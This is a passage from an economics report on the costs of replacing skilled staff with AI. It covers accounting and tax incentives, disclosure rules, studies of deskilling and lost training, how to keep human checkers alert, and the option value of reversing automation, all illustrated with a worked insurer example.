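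Suppose accountants did treat trained staff as an asset, and the insurer had spent $60,000 on recruiting and training each reviewer and still carried the full $6m on its balance sheet. Dismissing them would force it to write off the $6m, which would cost 4.5 cents a share after tax, and official profit would fall sharply in year 1. But companies often leave write-offs out of adjusted profit too, so the managers most tempted to cut staff for the sake of that figure would probably go ahead.

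### Do investors notice?

Investors can look beyond the accounts by reading about layoffs and talking to former employees, and they can lower their valuation of a company that they think has lost its expertise. If they did this well, it would matter much less that the accounts leave out these costs.

The best-known test concerns a related quality, employees' satisfaction with their company. Edmans (2011), in *Does the stock market fully value intangibles?*, followed the shares of the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America", a list first published as a book in 1984 and later every year in *Fortune* magazine. If investors already valued satisfied staff correctly, these shares would be expensive when the list came out and would earn ordinary returns afterwards. Instead, from 1984 to 2009 they earned 3.5% a year more than expected, after allowing for movements in the whole market and for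 differences in returns linked to a company's size, how cheap its shares are, and how they have recently performed. Compared with other companies in the same industries, they earned an extra 2.1% a year.

Over 25 years, a return of 3.5% a year above the benchmark would leave an investor with more than twice as much money as the benchmark itself. The companies' profits also beat analysts' forecasts by more than other companies' did, and their shares rose more when they announced results. High returns can be a reward for hidden risk, but risk alone would not make analysts underestimate profits. The pattern is consistent with investors overlooking the benefits of a satisfied workforce until those benefits showed up in profits.

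Edmans's study cannot show that satisfaction produced the profits. Excellent managers may both please their staff and surprise investors who underrated them. Edmans controlled for many company characteristics, but nobody has a good measure of management quality. The result has held up reasonably well since. Advisor Perspectives' *Employee Satisfaction Has Led to Higher Equity Prices* (2021) reports newer research that again linked satisfaction to higher returns. However, a later international comparison by Edmans, Li and Zhang found the link in countries where companies can hire and dismiss people easily, such as the US and the UK, but not in Germany, where they cannot.

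The study is also only indirect evidence about AI, because it measured satisfaction rather than expertise. Still, the list of best employers covered mostly well-known companies, and a popular magazine published it every year. If investors were slow to price that information, they will probably be even slower to price what 100 reviewers knew about water damage.

This would make the incentive to cut stronger than in Stein's model, where investors allow correctly for managers' behaviour. Suppose investors believe that the insurer's extra 3 cents a year will last forever. Discounted at 8%, that is worth 37.5 cents a share today. But the changes in official profit in the table add up to a loss of 4.5 cents a share over the ten years, before discounting. A chief executive who sells in year 2 gets the inflated price, and whoever buys the shares takes the loss. Edmans's figures do not measure how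 often investors make this kind of mistake about layoffs, which remains an open question.

### Taxes on people and on software

US taxes also make people expensive compared with machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the tax system is biased against labour and that companies therefore automate more than is good for society. Brown, in an article for MIT's business school, reports that they put the average tax rate at 25% on labour over the last few decades and at 5% on equipment, software and buildings in the 2000s and 2010s. At 25%, a company must spend $1.33 for an employee to keep $1. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* gives a higher rate on labour, over 28.5%.

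Acemoglu and colleagues used an economic model to compare the tax system of the 2010s with the one that would work best. Moving to the better system would raise employment by 4.02% and workers' share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. A model of a whole economy can't be as precise as these decimal places suggest, and the results depend on how easily machines can replace people.

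Acemoglu and colleagues worry about automation that replaces workers without making anyone much more productive, and supermarket self-checkouts are a typical case. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this leaves out the useful work cashiers can do once they are away from the till. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, disputes the comparison of tax rates and argues that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. If these critics are right, the tax system may still favour machines, but removing the advantage could leave workers worse off.

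One reform that Acemoglu and colleagues considered was to limit bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of an investment from their taxable profit immediately instead of over its useful life. In July 2025, Congress instead permanently restored the immediate deduction of the full cost of most equipment and purchased software, after the deductible share had been shrinking since 2023. It also let companies deduct the cost of developing software in the US in the year they spend the money. Since 2022, they had been required to spread that cost over five years, with only a tenth deducted in the first. An insurer that builds a $5m claims system and pays tax at 25% now saves $1.25m in tax in the first year, up from $125,000.

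The law changes little for an insurer that rents its AI, because the insurer could already deduct both subscription fees and wages as it paid them. It can also deduct training costs immediately. For such a company, the remaining bias comes mainly from payroll and income taxes on wages.

Taxes also differ from the accounting rules in that they influence a patient family owner at least as much as a manager with a quarterly target. A faster tax deduction gives a company cash sooner but hardly changes its reported profit, because accountants set the early saving against the higher tax the company will owe later. So if taxes lead companies to replace too many people, more far-sighted managers will not solve the problem.

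### The case for leaving people off the balance sheet

Accountants have good reasons for the present rules. A company does not own its employees, and nobody can reliably measure what their knowledge is worth. If managers could put a value on their workforce, a company in trouble might hide a loss by reporting a rise in "human capital". According to the IFRS Foundation, the board behind IAS 38, in explaining the standard, treats control as essential to any intangible asset.

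The objection about ownership is stronger than the one about measurement, because a workforce's value can be estimated. In a takeover, valuers often estimate what it would cost to recruit and train a replacement workforce. They need the figure to value other assets, such as a customer list. It may be a poor estimate of the workforce's value, since training a reviewer can cost far less than she saves the company by questioning one fraudulent claim.

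However, both objections apply only to the balance sheet. A company can publish how many experienced people left last year and what it spent on training without treating its employees as assets it owns. This makes disclosure the more promising remedy, and US regulators have tried it in two ways.

### What US companies have to disclose about their staff

In August 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, voted to make listed companies describe their human capital in their annual reports. According to *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (2026), a survey by the law firm Gibson Dunn, companies must give their number of employees and any human capital measures that managers use to run the business, such as measures of staff development or retention. This applies only if the information is material, meaning important to understanding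 the business. A company that does not track how much experience it is losing therefore has no measure of that loss to report.

Each company chooses its own measures, so investors struggle to compare companies. The SEC had planned a stricter rule since 2021 but dropped it from its agenda in 2025. Gibson Dunn found that 85% of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, shortened their human capital sections in 2025, and 72% covered fewer topics. Much of the reduction came from cutting passages about diversity, and staff development was still among the most common topics. The shorter sections are therefore weak evidence that companies are hiding a loss of skills.

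The SEC's human capital rule was still in force in late November 2026, but the SEC may change or repeal it. In January, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) asked for ideas on how to stop the SEC's disclosure rules from "compelling the disclosure of immaterial information". Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists the human capital rule among those the SEC could reconsider. The SEC's 13 November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), covers executives' pay and would leave the human capital rule unchanged. But Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) reports that the SEC is also working on a proposal about business, risk and governance disclosure, and the human capital rule is one of the business disclosure rules. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists a general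 disclosure proposal for October, so the work appears to be late.

The other attempt comes from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules. Wages belong in the income statement, although Rohde calls labour one of the most visible costs "on a balance sheet". Many US companies have not shown wages separately in either statement, and instead spread them across income statement headings such as cost of sales and administration. Companies that follow international rules already have to disclose their total staff costs.

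ASU 2024-03, an accounting standard issued in November 2024, will require US listed companies to break down these expense headings in the notes to their accounts and show how much of each is employee pay. According to KPMG's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* (2025), it takes effect for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and for quarterly reports a year later. Most companies will publish their first full-year figures in early 2028. *Human Capital* (2026), a post on a blog for pay specialists, pointed out in August that companies must prepare for this even though the SEC has not gone ahead with detailed rules of its own.

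ASU 2024-03 adds detail without changing how companies calculate profit, according to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*. Companies will still expense training immediately, and lost expertise will still have no line item. The insurer's notes would show employee pay falling by $10m while other costs rose by $6m. Investors could infer that something had taken over the reviewers' work, but not whether the people who left were trainees or the ones who had taught everyone else.

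## What knowledge and oversight capacity does a firm lose when AI takes over the work?

A firm that hands a department's work to AI loses knowledge in stages. Experienced employees take their knowledge with them when they leave. Those who stay to check the AI lose practice over the following months. When they retire years later, the firm may have nobody who has learned the job.

Suppose the insurer keeps ten of its 100 claims reviewers to check the AI's decisions. How much knowledge and oversight capacity it loses depends on which reviewers it keeps, how much work they still do without the AI, whether anyone is learning from them, and whether they have a reason to stay alert.

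### Experienced people leave

Economists call the loss of a firm's production know-how organisational forgetting. The best-known case is the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built from around 1970. Workers usually need fewer hours per aircraft as they build more, and at first the TriStar followed this pattern. But the hours per aircraft rose again after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) explained the rise by treating experience as a stock that fades, and estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of it a year.

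An old rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing is that labour per aircraft falls by 20% each time total experience doubles. By that rule, a factory that loses 39% of its experience needs about 17% more labour for each aircraft, so its productivity falls by much less than 39%.

Estimates of how quickly firms forget what they know vary widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Their estimates imply that a yard would keep only about 3% of its know-how a year after it stopped building. In *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?*, Thompson (2007) returned to the original records and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. He found much slower forgetting, and possibly none.

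The aircraft evidence is disputed too. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes economists' research on strikes at the makers of the TriStar and MD-80 jets. Supervisors and managers kept working while production workers were on strike. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level. The economists argue that a firm loses less knowledge when its managers understand production. If so, an insurer that keeps its ten best reviewers may retain much more than a tenth of the department's knowledge. But dismissed reviewers, unlike strikers, may not come back.

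None of these manufacturers had automated the work. A factory that loses know-how during a slowdown regains it when orders pick up, because its employees build the extra aircraft. An insurer that uses AI to handle claims can process more of them every year without its employees gaining any experience with claims.

### The remaining staff lose practice

Some of the most direct evidence on lost practice comes from medicine. Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once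 they were used to having it.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

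However, a change in the patients might explain part of this result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The same doubt applies to the examinations done with the AI switched on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than before the centres had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If it wasn't, either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

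A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

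| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's performance from start to end. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured. The drop in Poland may therefore be a temporary lapse in attention that disappears once the AI is gone. That would reassure a firm that wants to return work to its staff, but it would be less reassuring for one that relies on the same people to catch errors while the AI is running. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in detecting them.

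The evidence from medicine is still very thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish study. The doctors in both countries also still did every examination themselves. A reviewer who only approves an AI's decisions gets less practice than they did, and may lose skill faster.

### Learning a new skill with AI

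Employees also have to learn new things, such as how to handle a new type of policy. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, tested whether AI gets in the way of such learning. The participants were 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a set of tools for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

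The AI group's average score was 4.15 points lower, out of a possible 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Finding errors is also the skill people most need when checking an AI's work.

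Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The four participants who simply let the AI write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven others who asked only conceptual questions and solved their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may simply have been keener to learn.

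The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards, so it cannot show what happens over a year at work. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its effect on speed is weak evidence about current tools. Shen and Tamkin expect more autonomous coding tools to harm learning more, because a user can get a result without having to think of a good question.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. They may already have been struggling, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one based on random assignment. Both studies suggest that a firm could preserve some skill by asking employees to attempt a case before they see the AI's answer, though it would lose some of the time the AI saves.

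### Nobody trains successors

Junior employees in law, finance and similar professions accept long hours or modest wages for routine tasks, and in return they get much of their training by watching experts use their judgment. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study of office closures and returns at a large US company, which found that young software engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues and later wrote better code.

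In 2017, Garicano and Rayo modelled a single apprenticeship in which the apprentice has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, because a fully trained apprentice can leave. The expert therefore teaches slowly and receives the apprentice's labour in return during the training. In 2025 they extended the model to AI. If software can do an apprentice's routine work, the apprentice has less to offer, and the expert may no longer find the training worthwhile. But AI can also make a partly trained apprentice more productive, which gives the expert a reason to keep teaching.

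Ide extends the question to a whole economy, in which people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they start with no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't repossess knowledge. The most they can do is work for free, and even then more novices want to work for the top experts than those experts can take.

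If each expert needs four novices to run a project, and there are as many novices as experts, only a quarter of the experts can find enough staff. Competition ensures that they are the best quarter. The whole next generation learns from them, which is how knowledge grows in the model.

Now suppose a machine takes over one novice's share of each project. Each expert then needs three novices instead of four, so a third of experts can run projects rather than a quarter. Output rises at once, because the machine does the routine tasks better and more experts are working. Every novice still has a job. But some who would have learned from the top quarter of experts now learn from weaker ones, and later pass on weaker skills.

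How much training fewer novices slows the growth of skill depends on how rare outstanding experts are. If the share of experts with a skill above q is proportional to q^(−κ), and each working expert trains n novices, skill grows by a factor of n^(1/κ) per generation. With κ = 3, an invented value, four novices per expert give growth of 59% per generation and three give 44%. Going from four novices to three therefore makes the next generation about 9% less skilled than it would have been, which is enough to cancel a 10% jump in output, and the gap widens with every later generation.

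In Ide's model, a top expert who replaces a novice with a machine ignores what the novice would have earned later with better training, because the novice cannot pay the expert for that training. This loss is an externality, so experts who planned decades ahead would make the same choice.

AI could also have the opposite effect. If it reduces the time an expert needs to supervise each project, the expert can run more projects. An expert running two projects with three novices on each would train six people instead of the original four, so the best experts would train more people and growth would speed up. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the more pessimistic case better, perhaps because current AI saves experts too little time or because experts have limited attention. The first reason could weaken quickly as AI improves. Ide also assumes that novices learn only from people, and the model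 does not estimate how large either effect is in practice.

### What the data on young workers show

Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. In an August 2026 update to their research on US employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI is reducing employment across the economy, and the update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

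Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied the career histories of about 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to bring generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the gap came from slower hiring rather than dismissals. By hiring fewer junior workers, a firm can reduce its supply of future experts without laying anyone off.

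Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but US interest rates were also rising fast, technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring spree, and the tax rules for software development had just become less generous. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare workers within the same firm to account for shocks that hit the whole firm. Such shocks can still affect juniors more, because a firm short of money often stops recruiting them first. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also differ from others in ways that affect junior hiring.

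Even if AI is the cause, fewer junior jobs do not necessarily mean less training per person. Ide notes that the data do not yet show where young workers go instead, though press reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Some large employers have moved in the other direction. IBM, for example, has announced more entry-level hiring. It will take years to find out whether today's smaller intake leaves firms short of experts.

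### The cost of keeping a checker alert

Even a reviewer who has kept all her skill can catch the AI's errors only if she looks for them. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that the rarer these errors become, the more it costs a firm to motivate her to look.

Suppose a reviewer values the effort of carefully checking a claim at $2. Her employer cannot see whether she is paying attention, but eventually learns whether each claim was handled correctly. It pays her W for each correct claim and nothing for a wrong one. If the AI errs with probability p and she approves everything without looking, she collects W on a share 1 − p of the claims. If she checks, she earns W on every claim, less $2 of effort. She will check only if W − 2 is at least (1 − p)W, so W must be at least 2/p.

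If each uncaught error costs the insurer $2,000, checking saves it an average of $2,000 × p per claim.

| AI's error rate | Pay per claim needed to keep her checking | Average saving per claim from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $200 |
| 5% | $40 | $100 |
| 1% | $200 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 |

Checking a claim takes $2 of effort, which is worthwhile if the AI errs on more than 0.1% of claims. But paying for the check in this way is worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 3.2%. Between those rates, the insurer will either drop the check or keep a reviewer who approves nearly everything. So if the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, more errors can get through than before, because at 5% a person was catching them.

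The insurer could instead pay a bonus for each error the reviewer catches. At a 1% error rate the bonus would have to be $200, which averages only $2 a claim. But someone competent must confirm that the AI was wrong, and in a disputed case that takes another experienced reviewer. The insurer could also plant false claims among the real ones, much as airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. If 4% of the claims were planted errors, the pay needed would fall from $200 to about $40, which is still twice what checking saves. The calculation ignores the professional pride that leads many people to work carefully, but pride may be harder to sustain in a job where nearly every check finds nothing.

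### Why the losses are hard to see

Rohde argues that managers who mistake plausible AI output for real ability may also overlook these losses as they build up. They hire fewer people and depend more on outside software, while checking takes more effort and fewer juniors enter the profession. A firm can keep processing claims at full speed while losing the people who could get it working again after a failure. The argument is conceptual, and Rohde does not measure this sequence in any firm.

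Measuring this loss would be difficult. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments can show what people have learned, but only on a small scale. Usage data from AI systems cover huge numbers of people but record what they produce, not what they could do alone. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

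A firm could check what its staff can still do without AI by testing them, as competitive programming contests do. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limit on AI. Two users can submit equally good programs even if one has learned from the AI and the other has only copied it. Major international contests ban AI and supervise entrants in person, and Yao found patterns consistent with their qualifying rounds admitting the learners and excluding the copiers. Every few months, an insurer could similarly give its claims reviewers a batch of old claims to decide without AI. The test would cost little, but a manager who has just reported a saving may not want to know the result.

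### Recorded knowledge and skills nobody needs

AI can also preserve and teach what experienced people know. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer support staff who received suggestions from an AI that had learned from past conversations, including those of the best employees. Staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. During outages, staff who had used the system for some time still worked faster than they had before getting it, which suggests they had learned from it. The study followed ordinary paid work over months, so it deserves more weight than a study of people spending an hour with an unfamiliar programming tool. But these staff still talked to customers themselves, so the finding may not apply where AI takes over the conversations.

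*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) distinguishes familiarity with a particular system, which automation can gradually absorb, from judgment that is lost when anyone tries to write it down. Li's example of such judgment is an oncologist working out with a patient and a divided family what the patient really wants. The claim that no AI could ever exercise this judgment rests on philosophy and social theory rather than tests. Much of what insurance claims reviewers know seems closer to familiarity. An AI with access to years of claims and phone notes might well learn on its own that a certain kind of water damage needs a phone call.

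However, recorded knowledge can go out of date, especially when people have a reason to get around it. Li describes how spammers and fraudsters study a system's defences and adapt. Once dishonest claimants learn which stories the insurer's AI accepts, its record of old frauds becomes less useful, and someone has to notice the new ones.

Other skills stop mattering. When accounting software took over the arithmetic, accountants spent more time on tax and bookkeeping strategy. An insurer would be wasting money if it paid its reviewers to practise work the AI does reliably, unless they needed that practice to spot the AI's mistakes or to take over if it failed. But the insurer has to decide which skills its reviewers can stop practising before it knows how the AI will fail.

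## How much is it worth to be able to reverse the decision?

An insurer that cannot predict how its AI will fail can still keep the ability to return to human reviewers. Economists would call this a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make or reverse a business decision later, when the company knows more.

The idea comes from financial options. Suppose an investor buys the right to purchase a share for $100 at any time this year. If the price rises to $130, the investor uses the option and gains $30. If it falls to $70, the investor does nothing and loses only the price of the option. Bigger swings in the share price make the option more valuable, because the investor benefits from the rises and can ignore the falls.

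Real options concern things such as factories, products and staff. *Real options?* (Byrne, Hurley and Pecchenino, 2018) lists the options to delay, expand, abandon or stage an investment among the common types. An insurer considering replacing its reviewers with AI has the option to wait. Once it has dismissed them, it has only the option to return to human review, and that option is worth less the more it costs to rebuild the department. A standard NPV calculation leaves out both options because it compares replacing the reviewers permanently now with never replacing them.

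### Why a positive NPV may not be enough

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company can pay a cost I, which it will never get back, for a project that is worth V today. V rises and falls unpredictably. The ordinary NPV rule tells the company to invest as soon as V is greater than I. Dixit and Pindyck's rule tells it to wait until V reaches a higher value, V*:

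V* = I × b/(b − 1)

The number b is always greater than 1 and depends on three things. One is the interest rate, r. Another is the payout rate, d, which is the yearly income from the project as a share of its value, and which the company misses while it waits. The last is the volatility, σ, which measures how much V typically swings in a year. The formula is:

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/σ² + √[((r − d)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

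To see where the rule comes from, suppose the company plans to invest once V reaches some target T. It will then gain T − I, but it doesn't know when, or whether, V will reach T. In the model, the promise of a dollar on the day V first reaches T is worth (V/T)^b today, so the whole plan is worth (T − I) × (V/T)^b. A higher target brings a larger gain, but the gain comes later and is less likely. These two effects balance at the best target, where T = b(T − I). Solving for T gives the rule.

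If the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4% and volatility is 20%, then r − d is zero, σ² is 0.04, and b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The project must therefore be worth twice its cost before the firm invests. Suppose it costs $10m and is worth $12m. Investing today gains $2m. Waiting until it is worth $20m gains $10m, and the prospect of that gain is worth 10 × (12/20)² = $3.6m today. Waiting for $16m or $25m instead would be worth slightly less.

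| Volatility | V* ÷ cost, payout rate 4% | V* ÷ cost, payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 2.76 | 1.78 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.28 |

The interest rate is 4% throughout the table. More uncertainty raises the hurdle, and a higher payout rate lowers it, because the company loses more income by waiting.

This theory makes the usual evidence of short-termism harder to interpret. A project that pays out 4% of its value each year and is worth twice its cost earns 8% a year on the money invested. A company that insists on 8% when the interest rate is 4% may therefore be allowing for the option it gives up by investing, rather than being short-sighted. But when a company is considering replacing people with AI, raising the discount rate does not work as a rough allowance for that option, because it makes replacement look better, as it did for the insurer at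 20%.

The rule also assumes that the company can never undo the project. A company that dismisses its staff can usually pay to hire again, so the insurer needs a calculation that includes that cost.

### The insurer's three choices

In the original example, the insurer was certain to lose $6m a year from year 4. Suppose instead that the AI has an even chance of causing no delayed loss. Otherwise, errors and lost expertise cost $12m a year from year 4, so the average loss is still $6m a year. The insurer learns which outcome is true at the end of year 3 whether or not it has replaced its staff, perhaps because other insurers have tried the same system.

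At a discount rate of 8%, $1m a year in years 1 to 3 is worth $2.58m today, and $1m a year in years 4 to 10 is worth $4.13m. A single payment of $1m at the end of year 3 is worth $0.794m.

If the insurer replaces its reviewers permanently, it pays $4m in severance and saves $4m a year. If the AI works, the savings last ten years and the decision is worth $22.8m. If the AI fails, the savings last three years, the insurer then loses $8m a year for seven years, and the decision is worth −$26.8m. The average is −$2.0m, the same as in the original example.

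If the insurer waits, it saves nothing for three years. If the AI works, the insurer then replaces its reviewers, paying the severance at the end of year 3 and saving $4m a year from year 4, which is worth $13.4m today. If the AI fails, the insurer keeps its reviewers and neither gains nor loses.

The insurer can also replace its reviewers now and return to human review if the AI fails. It would then keep three years of savings, worth $6.3m after severance, and pay the reversal cost, R, at the end of year 3.

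| Present value, $m | AI works | AI fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace for good | +22.8 | −26.8 | −2.0 |
| Wait, then replace only if the AI works | +13.4 | 0 | +6.7 |
| Replace now, return if the AI fails | +22.8 | 6.3 − 0.794R | 14.6 − 0.397R |

Replacing now is better than waiting if 14.6 − 0.397R is greater than 6.7, so the reversal cost R must be less than about $19.9m, or two years of the old wage bill. The option to return adds $16.5m minus 0.397R to the value of replacing for good. If reversal costs $10m, for example, the option adds $12.6m. If reversal costs more than about $41.7m, the option is worth nothing, because the insurer would lose less by keeping a failing system than by paying to leave it.

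Caution is not always the better choice. If the insurer could recruit and train new reviewers for $60,000 each, R would be $6m, and the insurer should replace its staff immediately. But the full cost of reversal also includes the wages of trainees who cannot yet handle claims alone, the mistakes they make, and the AI fees the insurer pays in the meantime.

The chance that the AI fails matters as much as the reversal cost. If that chance were only one in four, replacing the reviewers now would be slightly better than waiting, even if the insurer could never reverse the decision. If it were three in four, replacing them now would be better only if reversing the decision cost less than about $11.9m.

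*Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (Bentolila and Bertola, 1990) applies similar reasoning to ordinary hiring and firing. When both cost money, a firm unsure about the future keeps some workers through a bad year because it may need them again. It also hesitates to hire in a good year because it may soon have to dismiss the new staff. In the paper's model, firing costs discouraged firing more than hiring and slightly raised average employment. Severance has a comparable effect on the insurer. If severance doubled to $8m, the reversal cost at which replacing now and waiting are equally good would fall from $19.9m to about $13.8m.

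### What a three-year horizon leaves out

A manager who expects to leave after three years still values replacing the reviewers at $6.3m, whether the AI works or fails, and sees no gain from waiting. The later savings, the chance of failure and the reversal cost don't affect the manager's calculation. If R is $30m, the manager still replaces the staff, although waiting would be worth $4.0m more to the insurer.

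If R is $10m, however, the same manager makes the right choice, though only by luck. Replacing staff quickly is therefore weak evidence of short-termism. The amount a company spends to keep a return to human staff affordable should be better evidence of how far ahead its managers plan, because that spending reduces profit immediately and pays off only if the AI fails.

Each $1m that the insurer takes off its reversal cost is worth about $397,000 today. Suppose that spending $1m a year for three years to keep a few senior reviewers, who would train juniors and handle a share of the claims without AI, would reduce R from $30m to $10m. The programme would cost $2.6m in present value and be worth $7.9m. It would also make replacing the staff now better than waiting. For the manager with a three-year horizon, its only effect would be to reduce the gain from $6.3m to $3.7m.

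Flexible contracts are another way to keep the option of reversing the decision. Byrne and colleagues describe Menlo Innovations, a software design company that takes on contractors when it has more work than its permanent staff can handle and lets them go when demand falls. An insurer could similarly pay former reviewers to remain available, but their skills would fade unless they regularly worked on claims. Byrne and colleagues also warn that people on such contracts may be less productive and less attached to the company. They add that a company saving money this way may be passing its costs to workers, who risk having no income, or to the state, which supports them when they have no work.

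### Trying AI on part of the work

Companies have options between replacing a whole department and doing nothing. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments whose value is affected by the questions the paper studies.

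In the model, AI brings a company a surplus of A × k × m in each of two periods, where A is the importance of the work, k is the company's ability to use AI, and m is the quality of the AI available. Full deployment has an unrecoverable cost but earns a surplus immediately. The company then gains only part of the benefit of any later improvement in AI, because upgrading the installed system may mean rebuilding connections to other software or changing supplier. A pilot costs less and earns nothing at first, but it raises k. After piloting or waiting, the company sees how good AI has become and deploys it only if that is profitable.

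Tewari illustrates the model with invented numbers. AI quality starts at 1, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12.

| Expected AI quality in period 2 | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When the system captures only 20% of later improvement, faster expected progress makes every option more valuable, but the pilot gains far more than immediate deployment. Expecting faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment. If the company can easily swap in newer models, deploying now is best. Greater uncertainty about AI quality, with the same average, makes piloting and waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of immediate deployment.

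Tewari assumes that deployment raises the company's own ability, k, from 0.8 to 1.0 because employees learn from using AI in real work. This may be true of a company that keeps its experts, but one that dismisses them could lose ability instead. In this model, if deployment reduced k from 0.8 to 0.6, the value of the system that captures 80% of later improvement would fall from 0.36 to −0.27. The pilot would then be the best choice, because the system's ease of upgrading would not make up for the lost expertise.

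A pilot is especially useful if a company can learn about AI only by using it. Suppose the insurer gives the AI a tenth of its claims, dismisses ten reviewers, and finds out after three years whether the system works. If the pilot's gains and costs are a tenth of those for full replacement, then a pilot, followed by full replacement if justified, is worth $7.5m minus 0.04 times the cost of rebuilding the whole department. If rebuilding would cost $30m, that is $6.3m, compared with $2.7m for replacing everyone at once. The value may be higher, because the 90 remaining reviewers could teach the new recruits.

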